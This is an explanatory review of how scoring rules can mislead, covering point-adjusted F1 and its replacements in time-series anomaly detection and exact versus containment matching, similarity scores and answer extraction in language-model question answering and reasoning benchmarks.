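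In a series of 100,000 readings with ten anomalies of 500 readings each, g is 0.05. With d set to 0.99, the detector raises about 1,000 alarms, of which about 50 are right and 950 are wrong. Without adjustment, precision is 0.05, recall is 0.01 and F1 is about 0.02. But each anomaly contains five alarms on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. After adjustment, the 50 correct alarms therefore count as about 4,970 correct detections, while the number of false alarms stays at 950. This raises precision to 0.84, recall to 0.99 and F1 to 0.91.

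The table gives the highest F1 that these formulas allow at several lengths, with 5% of readings anomalous.

| Length of each anomaly | Share of readings to flag at random | Adjusted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.10 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.37 |
| 100 | 2% | 0.77 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.92 |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 0.99 |

When anomalies are one point long, adjustment does nothing, and the formula reduces to the chance level for ordinary F1. DeepOD's version of the rule replaces every score inside an anomaly with the highest score there. The highest of 500 random numbers between 0 and 1 is 0.998 on average, so random scores inside an anomaly that long look like near-certain detections.

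The best random F1 also falls when anomalous readings are rarer. For anomalies of 100 readings, it drops from 0.77 to 0.35 when the share of anomalous readings falls from 5% to 0.5%, because there are fewer correct detections to outweigh the false alarms. Between 0.4% and 1.5% of readings were anomalous in the three data sets in the Donut paper, compared with 4% to 13% in the five that Kim and colleagues used. The rule was therefore probably less lenient on the data Xu and colleagues designed it for than on the benchmarks where it was later used, although the comparison also depends on how long the anomalies in the Donut data were.

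Real anomalies differ in length. In their appendix, Kim and colleagues extend the recall formula to this case by averaging 1 − d^L over the anomalies and weighting each by its length. A few long anomalies can therefore raise recall even if the detector misses most of the short ones. (The recall formula in the main text of the paper has an extra factor of 1/g in front of d^L, which is a slip. With g = 0.05, d = 0.99 and L = 90, it would give a recall of about −7. The appendix version is correct, and the conclusion does not change.)

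### Random scores against seven published detectors

Kim and colleagues posted their paper as a preprint in 2021 and presented it at AAAI, a major AI conference, in 2022. They compared random scores with seven detectors based on neural networks: OmniAnomaly, USAD, THOC, DAGMM, LSTM-VAE, MSCRED and GDN. For each detector, they took the best available score from the original papers or an earlier replication. Where none existed, they ran the detector's code themselves, searching over its settings. They averaged the random results over five runs, and for every method they used the threshold that gave it the best score.

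| Data set | Random scores, adjusted | Best published detector, adjusted | Random scores, unadjusted | Best published detector, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 0.969 | 0.935 (GDN) | 0.216 | 0.810 (GDN) |
| WADI | 0.965 | 0.855 (GDN) | 0.109 | 0.570 (GDN) |
| MSL | 0.931 | 0.927 (USAD) | 0.190 | 0.217 (GDN) |
| SMAP | 0.961 | 0.942 (MSCRED) | 0.227 | 0.333 (DAGMM) |
| SMD | 0.804 | 0.944 (OmniAnomaly) | 0.080 | 0.529 (GDN) |

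Random scores came first on four of the five data sets, though by only 0.004 on MSL. Only three of the 35 adjusted scores for published detectors were higher than the random score, all on SMD.

On both NASA data sets, the best published detectors scored above 0.92 with point adjustment, which made the data sets look nearly solved. Without it, none scored more than 0.333. On MSL, the best unadjusted result was 0.217, barely above the 0.190 that random scores achieved.

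The Anomaly Transformer was not in the comparison, but its adjusted scores are close to the random ones. It scored 0.941 on SWaT, 0.936 on MSL and 0.967 on SMAP, compared with 0.969, 0.931 and 0.961 for random scores. The two papers chose thresholds differently, so small gaps between the scores mean little. The Anomaly Transformer may still have skill, but its adjusted scores on these data sets cannot show that it does.

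Some of the published scores in the table may also not be directly comparable. For example, Kim and colleagues list THOC's 0.880 on SWaT as an adjusted score, although THOC's developers described adjusting their results only on MSL and SMAP. Such differences could change individual entries, but they cannot explain why random numbers scored above 0.93 on four data sets. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) later found the same weakness when it tested metrics on genuine, random and perfect detectors. Most metrics that score whole events separated genuine detection from random noise well, but random scores could still inflate some, including point adjustment.

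### Why SMD was different

Random scores did worse on SMD mainly because its anomalies are short. They last 90 readings on average, compared with hundreds to thousands on the other data sets. SMD also has the lowest share of anomalous readings, about 4%. With these two figures, the formulas give a random detector an F1 of at most 0.73.

The measured score was higher, at 0.804, probably because anomalies vary widely around the average length. *Revisiting OmniAnomaly for Anomaly Detection* (Alves, Martins and colleagues, 2026) counts 327 anomalies in SMD, lasting from 2 to 3,161 readings. The longest contains 85% of the anomalous readings on its server. A random detector that flags one reading in 1,000 on that server has a 96% chance of hitting this anomaly and raises about 20 false alarms. If it finds this anomaly and misses the other 29, its adjusted F1 is still 0.92. Kim and colleagues scored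 each server separately and averaged the results, so servers like this one would have raised the average score.

OmniAnomaly's score of 0.944 on SMD is well above the random score, so it probably reflects some skill, but it doesn't show that the neural network was needed. Alves and colleagues ran OmniAnomaly 100 times on each of the 28 servers and compared it with principal component analysis, a much older linear method that learns which measurements normally rise and fall together and ignores the order of the readings. Both methods used the same threshold-setting procedures. With adjustment, the linear method did about as well as OmniAnomaly, and without adjustment it did better. OmniAnomaly's average scores were also lower than those in the original paper.

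### Effects on the ranking of detectors

Point adjustment also changed which detectors looked best. On SMD, GDN has the highest unadjusted F1 of the seven detectors, but with adjustment it falls to fifth and scores lower than random numbers do. On SMAP, adjustment moves MSCRED from fifth to first.

Kim and colleagues measured how well adjusted and unadjusted F1 agree on SWaT and WADI, using three baselines and the five published detectors for which other papers had reported both scores. On SWaT the correlation was −0.59, almost entirely because of the random baseline, which has the highest adjusted score and the lowest unadjusted one. Among the five published detectors alone, the correlation is about +0.2. Five detectors are too few to establish a relationship in either direction, but a correlation this weak does not support reporting only the adjusted score.

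### Untrained models and raw input

If adjustment were the only problem, unadjusted scores would show how much the detectors had learned. To test this, Kim and colleagues compared those scores with two further baselines. One was the untrained network described earlier, and the other used the overall size of the last 120 readings as the anomaly score, with no network.

| Data set | Untrained network | Size of raw input | Published detectors that beat both |
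|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 0.789 | 0.781 | 2 of 7 |
| WADI | 0.331 | 0.353 | 1 of 7 |
| MSL | 0.236 | 0.239 | 0 of 7 |
| SMAP | 0.229 | 0.229 | 5 of 7 |
| SMD | 0.466 | 0.494 | 1 of 7 |

In 26 of the 35 comparisons, a published detector failed to beat both baselines. Five detectors beat both on SMAP, but most did so by less than 0.03, and the baselines there are hardly better than guessing, since random scores reach 0.227.

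GDN, a network that learns how the sensors relate to one another, has the strongest results. It scored 0.570 on WADI, well above both baselines. Kim and colleagues write that GDN beat the baselines on every data set, but their table lists it at 0.217 on MSL, below both. The results suggest that most of the published detectors had not been shown to need training, but not that training is useless for this task, since GDN did beat both baselines on the other four data sets.

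The raw-input baseline's F1 depends on window length, which has nothing to do with learning. When Kim and colleagues increased the window from 1 reading to 250, F1 on SWaT, WADI and SMAP fell slightly and then rose. A longer window is more likely to include a sudden jump, which raises the anomaly score of the whole window. Past a certain length the gain leveled off or reversed, perhaps because windows for normal readings began to include anomalies too. A new detector with a long window could therefore beat an older one with a short window without having learned more. A fair baseline needs the same window length as the detector it is compared with.

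### When unadjusted F1 is too harsh

Kim and colleagues did not conclude that everyone should simply report unadjusted F1. Unadjusted F1 depends on each reading having a reliable label, but people often label a whole period as anomalous when the fault comes and goes within it. That would explain why some readings labeled anomalous in SWaT look normal.

Point adjustment can give the more accurate score when an attack label also covers normal readings. Suppose a label covers 500 readings, but the sensors depart from normal in only 100 of them, in several short bursts. A detector that flags exactly those 100 has made no mistake that an engineer would recognize. Without adjustment, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.20 and its F1 is 0.33. With adjustment, its F1 is 1.

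Kim and colleagues trace the motive for point adjustment to incomplete labeling of this kind. Xu and colleagues had given a different reason, that operators don't care about individual readings, and had treated the labels on their own three data sets as complete. Elsewhere in their paper, Kim and colleagues also describe the reason based on operators, that a single alert during an anomaly is enough for them to act on, but they too leave out the condition about delay.

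Labeling each reading would remove this reason for point adjustment, but "Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection" (2022) argues that this would often cost too much. The paper instead proposes reporting unadjusted F1 alongside PA%K, a stricter version of the rule that gives a detector credit for a whole anomaly only if it flags more than K percent of that anomaly.

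## The metrics that replaced point adjustment, 2022–2026

PA%K credits a detector with a whole anomaly only if it flags more than K% of that anomaly's readings. The metric ranges from ordinary point adjustment at K = 0 to plain F1 at K = 100. Raising K sharply lowers a random detector's score. At K = 20, such a detector must flag more than 20% of all readings, including normal ones, to get credit for a long anomaly. If 5% of the readings are anomalous, its F1 is then about 0.34, compared with up to 0.99 under ordinary point adjustment.

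The choice of K is subjective, so some researchers compute F1 at every K from 0 to 100 and report the area under the curve, as in *Time Series Anomaly Detection using Diffusion-based Models* (2023). PA%K still gives no credit for an alarm that comes one reading too early, and it does not account for how late an alarm comes. Other replacements try to address timing.

### Range-based and affiliation scores

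A more flexible scheme already existed when point adjustment began to spread. Tatbul, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Precision and Recall for Time Series*, scored whole anomalies instead of single readings. For each anomaly,

recall = α × existence + (1 − α) × overlap

Existence is 1 if the detector flagged any part of the anomaly and 0 otherwise. Overlap is the share of the anomaly that it flagged. Users choose α, and they can also weight overlap by position and reduce it if the alarms come in fragments. The position weights could have restored the delay condition that later users of point adjustment dropped. If the weights fall from 10 to 1 across a ten-reading anomaly, flagging only the first reading earns an overlap of 10/55, or 0.18, and flagging only the last earns 1/55, or 0.02.

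The weakness of range-based scoring is its precision, which is averaged over unbroken runs of alarms, so a run of one reading counts as much as a run of thousands. Huet, Navarro and Rossi (2022), in *Local Evaluation of Time Series Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, built a detector to exploit this. It finds one anomaly that a simple threshold can catch, switches its alarm on and off within that anomaly, and flags every reading outside it. On a record of New York taxi passengers, this produced eleven tiny correct runs and two enormous, mostly wrong ones. Range-based precision was 0.88 and F1 was 0.86, while the best real detector had an F1 of 0.35. The detector has to locate one anomaly, so it isn't quite a no-skill baseline, but an operator would learn almost nothing from its alarms.

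Huet and colleagues proposed affiliation precision and recall instead. The method divides the timeline into zones by assigning each moment to its nearest anomaly. It then measures how far each alarm is from the anomaly in its zone and compares that distance with random placement. Suppose a zone is 100 readings long with a ten-reading anomaly in the middle. An alarm ten readings outside the anomaly scores 0.70, because 70% of randomly placed alarms would land farther away. An alarm inside the anomaly scores 1. A zone's precision is the average score of its alarms. Its recall similarly scores the distance from each moment of the anomaly to the nearest alarm. The method then averages precision and recall over zones, so a cluster of alarms in one place cannot dominate the result.

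However, a detector with no skill can score well above zero. One that flags everything gets a precision of about 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of about 0.67. Huet and colleagues say that a precision near 0.5 is no better than chance, but a reader who sees only the F1 would probably think the detector had some skill. On the taxi data, their own useless detector had an affiliation F1 of 0.70, slightly higher than all three real detectors.

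### ROC curves, precision-recall curves and VUS

All of these scores need a threshold, and researchers often chose it using the test labels. A curve covers every threshold. To draw one, researchers start with a threshold so high that nothing triggers an alarm, lower it step by step, and plot the results. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false positive rate, which is the share of normal readings that trigger an alarm. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. The area under either curve (AUC) is 1 for a perfect detector.

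AUC-ROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous reading has a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so a detector that assigns random scores averages 0.5. Its average AUC-PR is roughly the share of readings that are anomalous.

The ROC and precision-recall curves can give very different impressions when anomalies are rare. Suppose a series has 30,000 readings, 100 of them anomalous, and at some threshold a detector flags 90 of the anomalous readings and 1,495 of the normal ones. This looks excellent on the ROC curve, with a recall of 0.90 at a false positive rate of 0.05. But precision is 90/1,585, or about 0.06, which means about 17 of every 18 alarms are false.

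Volume under the surface (VUS) adds tolerance for timing errors to both curves. *VUS* (Boniol, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) explains that people rarely mark the exact start and end of an anomaly, and that detectors often react slightly early or late. VUS therefore puts a buffer on either side of each anomaly and treats the readings there as partly anomalous, with a label that falls from 1 at the boundary to about 0.71 at the buffer's outer edge. It also multiplies recall by the share of anomalies that the detector hit at least once. The final score, called VUS-ROC or VUS-PR depending on the curve, is the average area under the curve across all buffer lengths from zero to some maximum.

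Boniol and colleagues call VUS parameter-free because it averages over thresholds and buffer lengths. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), a survey of metrics, points out that someone still has to choose the maximum buffer length.

### Re-scoring the published detectors

In *Position*, Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024) re-ran published deep-learning detectors and compared them with much simpler methods. Their strongest baseline was principal component analysis (PCA), the linear method that later matched OmniAnomaly on the server data. The table compares PCA with the best of six deep detectors, with and without point adjustment. WADI appears twice because papers had used different subsets of its sensors, often without specifying which.

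| Data set | Best deep detector, adjusted F1 | PCA, adjusted F1 | Best deep detector, plain F1 | PCA, plain F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 0.941 | 0.895 | 0.810 | 0.833 |
| WADI, 127 sensors | 0.767 | 0.621 | 0.347 | 0.501 |
| WADI, 112 sensors | 0.833 | 0.783 | 0.571 | 0.655 |
| SMD | 0.929 | 0.921 | 0.526 | 0.572 |

In every row, the best deep detector beats PCA with adjustment but loses to PCA without it. PCA also comes out ahead on a corrected version of range-based F1, so the reversal does not depend on scoring each reading separately.

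To find out what the deep models had learned, Sarfraz and colleagues then trained a linear model to copy each one's predictions and used the copy as a detector. On SWaT, the copy of GDN scored 0.808 against the original's 0.810, and the copy of TranAD, a transformer, scored 0.800 against 0.799. On WADI, the copy of GDN did a little worse than the original and the copy of TranAD did better. Anything the networks had learned beyond what a linear model could copy hardly helped them find the labeled anomalies. The data may partly explain this, as Sarfraz and colleagues repeat a warning that researchers should stop using SWaT because it is unreliable. Every method in the comparison also had its threshold tuned on the test set.

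Liu and Paparrizos (2024), in *The Elephant in the Room*, also addressed data quality. Their benchmark, TSB-AD, has 1,070 series, which they selected from 40 data sets after removing those with doubtful labels. They tested 40 algorithms on it: 25 statistical methods, 10 neural networks and 5 foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad collections of data). They used a separate set of series for tuning.

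To choose a headline metric, they compared ten candidates on small artificial examples. The table gives the results for seven of them on two examples, random scores and an alarm just before the anomaly.

| Metric | Random scores | Alarm just before the anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Point-adjusted F1 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Affiliation F1 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Range-based F1 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| AUC-ROC | 0.56 | 0.50 |
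| VUS-ROC | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| AUC-PR | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| VUS-PR | 0.09 | 0.13 |

Only affiliation F1 and VUS-PR rated the near miss above random scores. But affiliation F1 barely separated most of the other examples, giving all twelve non-random ones 0.93 or more. VUS-PR also changed least when Liu and Paparrizos shifted the labels slightly in time, so they adopted it.

When methods were ranked by VUS-PR, more than half of the top 12 on single-variable series were statistical, and PCA applied to short stretches of the series ranked first. Neural networks did better on series with many variables, where a simple convolutional network and OmniAnomaly were both in the top three, so some published detectors still ranked well after re-scoring. Elaborate transformers generally did worse than simple networks.

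Paparrizos is also one of the inventors of VUS, and a later paper from the same circle of researchers found a flaw in it. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that longer buffers raise the score for guessing because they make more of the series count as partly anomalous. On TSB-AD's single-variable series, random scores averaged a VUS-PR of 0.03 without a buffer and 0.16 with buffers of up to 128 readings. The paper proposes AutoVUS, which picks a buffer for each anomaly by comparing the detector's gain with what chance would give, then subtracts the chance level. AutoVUS gives random scores 0.04. In one of the paper's examples, VUS-PR gave a clean detector 0.689 and one with a false alarm 0.608, while AutoVUS gave them 0.605 and 0.261.

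### Forty-one attempts with no skill

Most of the evidence that the new metrics resist random scores came from people who had proposed one of them. Lyu, who had proposed none, tried to make them fail in *Did We Actually Fix It?* (July 2026). The main test used the 250 series of the UCR Anomaly Archive, each with a single anomaly that typically covers 0.34% of the readings. Lyu checked the results on five other benchmarks (SMD, SMAP, MSL, NAB and PSM), although PSM has only one series.

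For each series, Lyu generated 41 anomaly scores with no information about where the anomaly was. Ten were independent random numbers, ten were random walks, ten had a single spike at a random place, ten had regular spikes and one was constant. An attempt succeeded if it reached 90% of the best result from six classical detectors, including PCA and isolation forest.

Lyu mainly varied N, the number of attempts from which someone reports only the best. Best-of-N reporting matters because most neural networks start from random weights and give a different score on every run. The table shows the share of UCR series on which the best attempt succeeded.

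| Metric | Typical score of one attempt | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 0.68 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 0.60 | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| AUC-ROC | 0.50 | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K, K = 50 | 0.02 | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| VUS-PR | 0.009 | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| AUC-PR | 0.006 | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| Range-based F1 | 0.009 | 1% | 3% | 6% |

With one attempt, a no-skill detector succeeded on at most 11% of the series under any replacement metric, and the other benchmarks gave similar limits. By this test, the replacements fixed the original problem. But with the best of three attempts, the detector succeeded on a quarter of the series under affiliation F1. With the best of all 41, affiliation F1 did worse than point adjustment, under which the detector succeeded on about 76% of the series.

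VUS-ROC and VUS-PR come from the same paper and software, and authors often report them side by side. With 41 attempts, a no-skill detector succeeded only under VUS-ROC on 131 series and only under VUS-PR on none.

Under range-AUC-PR, a precision-recall metric with a single fixed buffer, the best of 41 random attempts matched the real detectors on 52% of the series. The real detectors typically scored only 0.19 on those series, so they were easy to match. Under affiliation F1 and the ROC metrics, the real detectors scored 0.97 or more on the series where random attempts matched them, so low detector scores cannot explain those results.

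### Why luck raises ROC scores more

A typical UCR series has about 30,000 readings and one anomaly about 100 readings long. AUC-ROC depends on how high the anomalous readings rank among the normal ones. If every reading gets an independent random score, some anomalous readings rank high and others low, so the AUC-ROC stays close to 0.5. Even the best of 41 such attempts would rarely have an AUC-ROC above 0.6.

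In a random walk, each score is the previous one plus a small random step. Neighboring readings therefore have similar scores, so the whole anomaly lands at roughly one place in the ranking, as a single reading would. If that place is equally likely to be anywhere, one walk in ten gives an AUC-ROC above 0.9. With ten walks per series, the chance that at least one exceeds 0.9 is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. This simple model comes close to the 60% that Lyu measured.

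Suppose a lucky walk ranks the anomaly above 95% of the normal readings. AUC-ROC is 0.95, but the other 1,495 normal readings score higher than the anomaly. Any threshold low enough to catch the anomaly also triggers an alarm on all of them. Precision is therefore at most 100/1,595, or about 0.06, and AUC-PR is about 0.03. The real detectors had a median AUC-PR of 0.51. To reach 90% of that, a walk would have to rank the anomaly so high that only about 50 normal readings score above it, which would happen about once in 600 attempts.

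Affiliation F1 rises for a different reason. It measures an alarm's distance from an anomaly relative to the zone around that anomaly, and when a series has only one anomaly, the zone is the entire series. In a series of 30,000 readings with a short anomaly in the middle, a single alarm 1,500 readings away still scores about 0.90 on both precision and recall. If the data arrived once a minute, that alarm would be 25 hours off. About one in ten randomly placed alarms would land at least that close.

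Precision-recall metrics offer less protection against random scores when anomalies are common. On NAB, where anomalies typically cover 10% of the readings, the best of 41 random attempts succeeded on 25% of the series under VUS-PR and 35% under range-based F1. If an anomaly covers a tenth of a series, a random walk that ranks it above 95% of the normal readings has an AUC-PR of about 0.47, compared with 0.03 for a much rarer anomaly. The anomaly rate doesn't fully explain the results, since random attempts succeeded on only 9% of the series under VUS-PR on MSL, where the rate is 6.6%. On SMD, hardly any random attempts succeeded under most metrics, and Lyu attributes this to the real detectors' strong performance there.

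The 98% and 60% figures depend on Lyu picking the best attempt separately for each series. A researcher who chose one random seed for the whole archive and reported the average would gain far less, because good and bad luck would mostly cancel over 250 series. The best of 41 random walks would then average an AUC-ROC of only about 0.54. The risk is greatest when researchers select runs series by series, or when a benchmark consists of one long recording, as SWaT and PSM do. Lyu calls best-of-N reporting endemic in machine learning but did not measure how often researchers do it. The audit still gives researchers reason to state N and report a precision-recall metric next to any ROC score, and both take little effort.

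### Practice in 2026

Some new papers have dropped point adjustment. In *PaAno*, Park and Kang (2026) removed it from their evaluation and tested their small convolutional network on TSB-AD. *No Scale Left Behind* (2026) uses VUS-PR as its main metric.

Other papers still report point-adjusted F1. *Dual-Score Association-Discrepancy Enhancement for Early-Warning Multivariate Time-Series Anomaly Detection* criticizes the rule but uses it to make comparison with earlier work easier. It added affiliation and VUS-style scores as supplementary evidence after reviewers raised concerns. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) warns that adjusted F1 can overestimate performance, and reports it alongside plain F1 and the area under the PA%K curve. Reporting adjusted F1 helps when older papers give only adjusted scores, but the comparison is worth little on data where random numbers do as well as the methods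 being compared.

*When Does Causality Help in Multivariate Time-Series Anomaly Detection?* (2026) included random scores as a control. They reached an adjusted F1 of 0.981 on PSM, ahead of PCA, isolation forest and a third classical method, all at about 0.90. The paper also compared its new method with a plain version on 81 separate recordings. The improvement under adjusted F1 had almost no correlation with the improvement under VUS-ROC (0.02), so the recordings on which the method looked successful depended on the metric.

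Long computing times may also have slowed the change. Sylligardos and colleagues report that the standard VUS code took 7 hours and 38 minutes to score 32 detectors on TSB-AD's single-variable series, and that one recent survey left out some VUS results because they took too long to compute. Their version gives identical scores and is 76 times faster on average.

It is hard to tell how far the field has moved away from point adjustment. In 2024, *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* said that most methods still used it. *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection*, an October 2026 survey by Zhong, Yu and colleagues, strongly advises against it but does not count how many papers still rely on it. The survey concludes that a universally accepted standard "remains elusive" and that no single metric is enough.

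Their advice also differs from Lyu's. They find that plain F1 and PA%K work well for short anomalies. For long ones, they recommend VUS, without preferring VUS-PR to VUS-ROC, or two modified affiliation scores. Zhong had earlier led the paper that introduced those modified scores. The choice of metric can change which method ranks first. Lyu found that the metrics mostly agreed on the overall order of the six classical detectors, but the replacement metrics disagreed about which came first on 84% of the UCR series.

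## Matching answers to a reference, 2016–2026

The choice of rule can also change a ranking in question answering, where in one comparison it moved a model from last place to third. The rule has to decide whether the model's answer matches a reference answer. This can be difficult, even though it looks easier than scoring anomaly detection. People can phrase the same answer in many ways, and a wrong answer can contain the right words.

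SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, made exact match a standard scoring rule in 2016. Its questions were about Wikipedia passages, and each answer was a short piece of the passage. The scoring code put the system's answer and the reference into lower case, removed punctuation, articles and extra spaces, and marked the answer right if the two were then identical. Exact match rarely marks a wrong answer right, and it suited systems that copied from a text. Chat models tend to answer in sentences, which rarely match a short reference exactly, so many researchers switched to containment match, which marks an answer right if the reference appears anywhere in it.

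### Where containment match goes wrong

Suppose the question is who painted *Nighthawks*, and the reference is "Edward Hopper".

| Model's answer | Is it right? | Exact match | Containment match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edward Hopper | yes | right | right |
| It was Edward Hopper, in 1942. | yes | wrong | right |
| Hopper | yes | wrong | wrong |
| Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper | no | wrong | right |
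| Norman Rockwell, Grant Wood or Edward Hopper | no | wrong | right |

Exact match makes two strict errors here and no lenient ones, while containment makes one strict error and two lenient ones. The answer that rejects Hopper comes from *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026), a study of how chat models react when users challenge them. The last answer is a hedge, and a longer list would be even more likely to include the reference. A system with no knowledge of art could pass many such questions by listing every famous painter.

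Some scoring code, including Tran's, accepts an answer that either contains the reference or is part of it, so that "Hopper" isn't wrongly rejected. But "Edward" is also part of the reference, so it passes too.

The rule also needs to define what counts as an appearance. If any matching string counts, the reference "art" appears in "party". Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, tested a small language model on 396 questions. The model scored zero under exact match because it rarely wrote only the short answer. It passed 41 questions when any matching string counted and 35 when the reference had to appear as whole words. When they disrupted the model by overwriting part of its internal state, it passed about four questions per run under the looser rule and one under the stricter rule, so most of its remaining score came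 from loose matching.

Containment is especially risky when the prompt includes the reference. Tran took 139 questions that the model Mistral-7B had answered wrongly twice, told it the correct answer and asked again. When the message presented the answer as a retrieved note, containment counted 71% of the new answers as right, while a language model that graded the full answers accepted only 25%. Mistral had often repeated the correct answer inside a longer sentence, and sometimes rejected it. With a plainer message, containment accepted 72% and the language model 55%. The same problem could occur in any test that gives a model documents to search, since the model can repeat the reference without giving it as its answer.

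### When exact match understates ability

*The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain* (El Hamdani, Bonald and colleagues, 2024) compared three scoring rules on 8,920 questions about laws and court cases. The rules were exact match, alias match, which also accepts any alternative name on a list ("U.S.A." for "United States of America"), and containment, which accepts any answer that contains the reference or an alias. The table shows precision, the share of attempted questions that each rule counted as right, for five of the eight models. The prompt gave five examples and allowed the model to answer "I don't know".

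| Model | Exact match | Alias match | Containment match |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaulLM | 35.6% | 73.2% | 81.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 25.0% | 45.3% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.1% | 11.1% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32.1% | 58.2% | 62.6% |
| Phi-3 | 34.4% | 49.4% | 62.6% |

Mistral-7B came last of the eight under exact match and third under containment. Exact match clearly understated the accuracy of most of these models. Accepting listed aliases was enough to double the score of SaulLM, a version of Mistral-7B trained further on legal texts. An answer that consists only of a listed alias is almost certainly right, so this gain is probably real.

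Mistral's gain is harder to interpret, because 52 of its 63 points depend on containment. El Hamdani and colleagues describe a question whose correct answer is "United States". An answer that names "the state of Louisiana, United States" is false but passes. They inspected cases like this by hand and added rules to catch them, but they don't report how many false answers still passed. About 35% of the questions ask which jurisdiction a law or case belongs to. An answer listing every country would probably pass most of them unless the added rules caught it.

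Whether extra words should count as an error depends on what the answer is for. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on finding or calculating values in long, structured replies from software such as hotel booking systems. Exact match and containment scores differed more when models wrote the answer themselves than when they wrote code to extract it, because models writing the answer themselves tended to add text around the value. A person can ignore that text, but a program that expects only a price may fail on it. In that case, exact match correctly marks the answer wrong, while containment would overstate how well the system works.

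### Similarity scores and a benchmark of ciphers

Instead of choosing between right and wrong, a rule can give partial credit for text that resembles the reference. Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, did this with encrypted messages. They encrypted 501 texts in nine ways, asked language models to recover the originals, and scored the results partly by normalized Levenshtein similarity:

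similarity = 1 − (edits needed) / (length of the longer text)

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. Identical texts score 1. Turning "kitten" into "sitting" takes three edits, and the longer word has seven letters, so the similarity is 1 − 3/7, or about 0.57.

Maskey and colleagues also scored random "Lorem Ipsum" filler text as if it were a decryption. It never matched the original exactly, but its average similarity was 0.18. Two unrelated texts of similar length usually share some letters and spaces in the same order, so the edit count rarely reaches its maximum. The researchers therefore treat about 0.18 as the floor for a completely wrong answer.

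Without that floor, a reader might think that every model had some success. Mistral-7B averaged 0.17 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.22, but both had an exact match rate of 0.00. On AES, a modern cipher that none of the models could break, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.21.

The floor also raises the averages of better models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an average similarity of 0.48 over the nine ciphers. It solved nearly all messages in three ciphers and at most 1% in each of the other six, yet those six contribute about 0.15 of the 0.48. Rescaling the average so that random text scores 0 and a perfect decryption scores 1 gives 0.37, much closer to the exact match rate of 0.32.

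Scores well above the floor do reflect partial success, but the part the model got wrong may be the important one. In one test, a model decrypted "The discovery of CRISPR-Cas9" as "the construction of blue box9" and got the rest of the sentence right, for a similarity of 0.70. The decryption has the right structure, but a reader couldn't tell from it what the message was about.

### Finding the final answer in a page of mathematics

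Mathematics answers are easier to compare, since two numbers are either equal or not. But models usually write out their working, so the scoring code has to find the final answer. One approach is to take the last number in the output, as Tran does for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. If the reference is 12 and the model writes "She needs 12 eggs, which is 1 dozen", the code extracts 1 and rejects a correct answer (a strict error). If the model writes "The answer is 15, although my first estimate was 12", the code extracts 12 and accepts a wrong answer (a lenient error).

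The other common approach is to ask the model to put its final answer in a box, using a typesetting command, and have the scoring code read only what is inside. This avoids both mistakes, but a model that solves the problem and omits the box gets no credit. The code also has to treat 1/2 and 0.5 as equal.

Answer extraction can go wrong even when the question has a short answer. In Tran's study, Llama-3-8B kept writing past the end of its turn and repeated its answer. The matcher missed answers that ran straight into the following text, and cutting the output at the right place changed 9% to 19% of the labels for the model's second answers. Qwen3 at first seemed to correct 40 of 200 answers when Tran simply asked it again, but Tran had cut off its output before it finished reasoning, and withdrew the result. The median for the tests Tran kept was 2 corrections in 200.

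Base models are particularly hard to score this way because they have been trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) describes a base model that continued a multiple-choice question with a wrong option, "C", and then an explanation of why C was wrong. A textbook page could plausibly continue the same way. Code that reads only the first letter would record a failure of reasoning, even though the text that follows explains why C is wrong.

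### Reinforcement learning and under-scored starting models

If a rule requires a particular format, a model can raise its score just by learning the format. When Phi-3 had to answer every legal question, adding five examples to the prompt raised its precision from 0.0% to 27.0% under exact match but lowered it from 62.3% to 57.2% under containment. The examples had taught Phi-3 to answer briefly, so its higher exact match score did not reflect greater legal knowledge.

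In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that something similar had happened in research on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs. They examined seven widely shared papers that reported better mathematical reasoning, several of them after surprisingly weak training signals. In one paper the model was trained on a single example, and in three the reward was the model's own confidence. They found that most of the papers reported a score for the starting model well below the one published by its developers or independent evaluators. Quite a few of the trained models were worse than their starting models when properly scored.

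The best-known of the seven was *Spurious Rewards*, which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, with several kinds of reward, some of them unrelated to whether an answer was right. It reported a starting score of about 49% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, while a separate standardized evaluation had measured 64.3%. The table adds each reported gain to 49% and compares the result with 64.3%.

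| Reward used in training | Reported gain, in points | Gain over 64.3%, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | about 14 |
| The model's own majority answer | 26.5 | about 11 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | about 9 |
| Correct answer to one example | 24.4 | about 9 |
| Random | 21.4 | about 6 |
| Correct format only | 16.4 | about 1 |

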